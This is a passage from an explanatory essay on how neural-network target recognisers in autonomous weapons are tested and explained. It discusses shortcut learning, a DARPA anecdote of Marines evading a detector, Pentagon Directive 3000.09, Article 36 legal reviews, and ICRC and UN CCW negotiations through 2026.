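The case for explanation is strongest here. Someone who knows that a recogniser counts wheels can predict, without testing it on pictures of muddy vehicles, that it will fail in deep mud. A correct account of the mechanism extends to conditions that nobody could arrange for a test. But in the studies on images, the methods for tracing a network's computation had not both found an unsuspected shortcut and confirmed that the classifier relied on it. Confirming an explanation also takes controlled changes to the input or the network, so an approver who demands one will still need to look at test results.

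People trying to defeat a recogniser may find its weaknesses without an explanation of how it works. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former soldier, retells a story from Phil Root of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent several days teaching a system to detect walking Marines, and then eight Marines tried to reach it unseen. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and disguised himself as the tree as he walked. All eight succeeded. Like the tank legend, the anecdote has passed through several people, but Scharre names his source, who ran the research. The story doesn't show that the system used a shortcut, since a somersaulting Marine looks different from the walking Marines it was trained on. It does suggest that testers who are free to try odd tactics can find in a day weaknesses that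 a planned test programme would miss.

An explanation also creates a secrecy problem that medicine doesn't have. If a recogniser's file records that the recogniser depends on the gap between the wheels, an enemy who obtains the file knows what to cover. A detailed list of failed tests creates the same problem.

### Designers and operators

In *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood asks who in an army would benefit from an explanation. He notes that the Red Cross and the Pentagon both treat explainability as relevant to weapons that use AI, but he thinks people expect too much of it. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, so the demand for explanations does not apply to them. Most of the rest use fairly simple kinds of AI, which engineers can explain without special effort. For the remaining opaque systems, which would include a neural network that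 recognises vehicles, Wood argues that explanations mainly help designers and the people who troubleshoot faults.

An operator, however, may have only seconds to decide. Wood thinks it matters more that operators train with the system and learn how to work with it than that they get explanations. He also worries that calling a system "explainable" could make people think mistakes are less likely and so check less.

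That last worry is reasonable, but there is little evidence about it. In the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, heatmaps made people who had not been warned slightly more cautious about the defective network and no more trusting of the sound one. But those people had no deadline, and no lives depended on their judgments.

Wood and Ghassemi's group work in different fields but make much the same distinction between using explanations before approval and relying on them during use. Before approval, engineers can use an explanation to decide what to test next, and a misleading one wastes some of their time. During use, a misleading explanation may be the only check before a wrong label leads to a strike. An approval process could sensibly require the developer to search for shortcuts by every available method, without counting a heatmap on the operator's screen as a safeguard.

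### The Pentagon's directive and legal reviews

American policy relies mainly on testing. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. Both must go through rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic trials, which must give enough confidence that the weapons function as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The 2012 version mentioned adaptive adversaries but not countermeasures.

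A held-out score does not meet this standard, and neither would an external test in which nobody tried to fool the recogniser. Under the directive, officials decide how much confidence is sufficient. The system must be tested again after later changes, which makes sense because copies of one network design can differ in the cues they use. Most weapons that select and engage targets on their own also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding.

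On understanding, the directive refers to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. The "traceable" principle requires the relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". Someone could satisfy this by knowing how engineers collected the data and trained the network, without knowing which cues the network uses. The "reliable" principle requires each AI capability to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and the Pentagon to test it within those uses, which is close to London's condition. For a recogniser, a well-defined use would have to specify the sensor, the range of angles, the terrain and the vehicles, because each can affect the result.

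Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires a legal review of any new weapon. Each state that has joined the protocol must determine whether using the weapon would "in some or all circumstances" break international law. The United States has not joined, but the Pentagon conducts its own legal reviews. Article 36 does not specify a method, set a minimum accuracy or require an explanation.

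The words about circumstances matter for a network that takes shortcuts. A lawyer has to judge whether the weapon can distinguish military targets from civilian ones, and a recogniser might do so in open country but fail in a town. A single average score would not show this difference. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol limits the review to the weapon's normal use, as the state expects it at the time of the review. A developer could argue that an unusual background falls outside normal use, but it would be hard to argue the same of camouflage.

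### The Red Cross and the United Nations text

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, has asked governments for a treaty that makes explanation a condition. The ICRC's published position (2022) recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". A more recent ICRC paper (2026) would ban weapons "whose functioning and effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained". If read literally, the newer wording is stricter in two ways. It covers how the weapon works as well as what it does, and "or" means that failing on any one count is enough for a ban. A recogniser with an excellent test record and no explanation might have passed under the older wording, because testers could predict its effects. Under the newer wording, approval would depend on how much explanation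 counts as sufficient.

Governments have been discussing the subject for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts (GGE) drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which it could adopt only if no member objected. The wording on testing and explanation changed several times.

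The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) does not contain the words "predictability", "reliability" or "explainability". It would prohibit using a weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Under the draft, states should also ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, including through testing and "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". The clause closest to shortcuts calls for measures against "unintended bias, including bias in data sets". These last provisions use "should", so they would not be binding even in a treaty.

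The campaign group Stop Killer Robots asked governments to restore the missing terms, arguing that nobody can adequately understand a weapon's effects without predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It also warned against relying on simulations. Some governments agreed in part. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of one session, a delegation supported mentioning simulations but wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat.

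By July 2026 the terms were back in the new draft, which required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The draft also called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". The word "variable" is an improvement, because a realistic test with the same grass behind every tank would miss a shortcut that depends on the grass.

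In the same paper, the ICRC asked that autonomous weapons be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would exclude objects that are military only because of their current use, and the paper's example is a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The restriction would also make a recogniser easier to judge. A recogniser is meant to identify a tank from the vehicle itself, so a tester can treat reliance on the surroundings as a fault. Whether the bus is a lawful target can change from day to day, so a recogniser would have to use the context, and a tester could no longer count that as a fault.

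Besides relying on tests and explanations, approvers can limit how a recogniser is used. Both the ICRC and the December draft would restrict the types of target, the duration and the area of operation. A recogniser that an army may use only against warships in open water for an hour will meet far less unfamiliar data than one used over towns for a week, so its test results will better predict its performance in the field. An enemy can still bring decoys into the permitted area.

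The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes. The final version again dropped the terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also dropped references to design and development, the stages at which a network acquires a shortcut. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text by insisting on changes. According to automatic transcripts from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute. In the same meeting the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that the report's measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can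 understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. An army could try to meet this requirement with tests alone.

Even the adopted text is not legally binding. Before the group adopted it, Türkiye said it could accept the report only if it was understood to create no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control.

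The text also covers only some target recognisers. The December draft describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator stepping in. A program that labels vehicles for an analyst, who then decides whether to recommend a strike, falls outside that description. The same network with the same shortcut could therefore count as part of an autonomous weapon in one system and as ordinary software in another.

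In November 2026, the CCW's review conference in Geneva had to decide what would happen next. By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiations on binding rules, including a majority of the treaty's members. After five days the conference agreed on less than that, as A News reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not given a clear mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.
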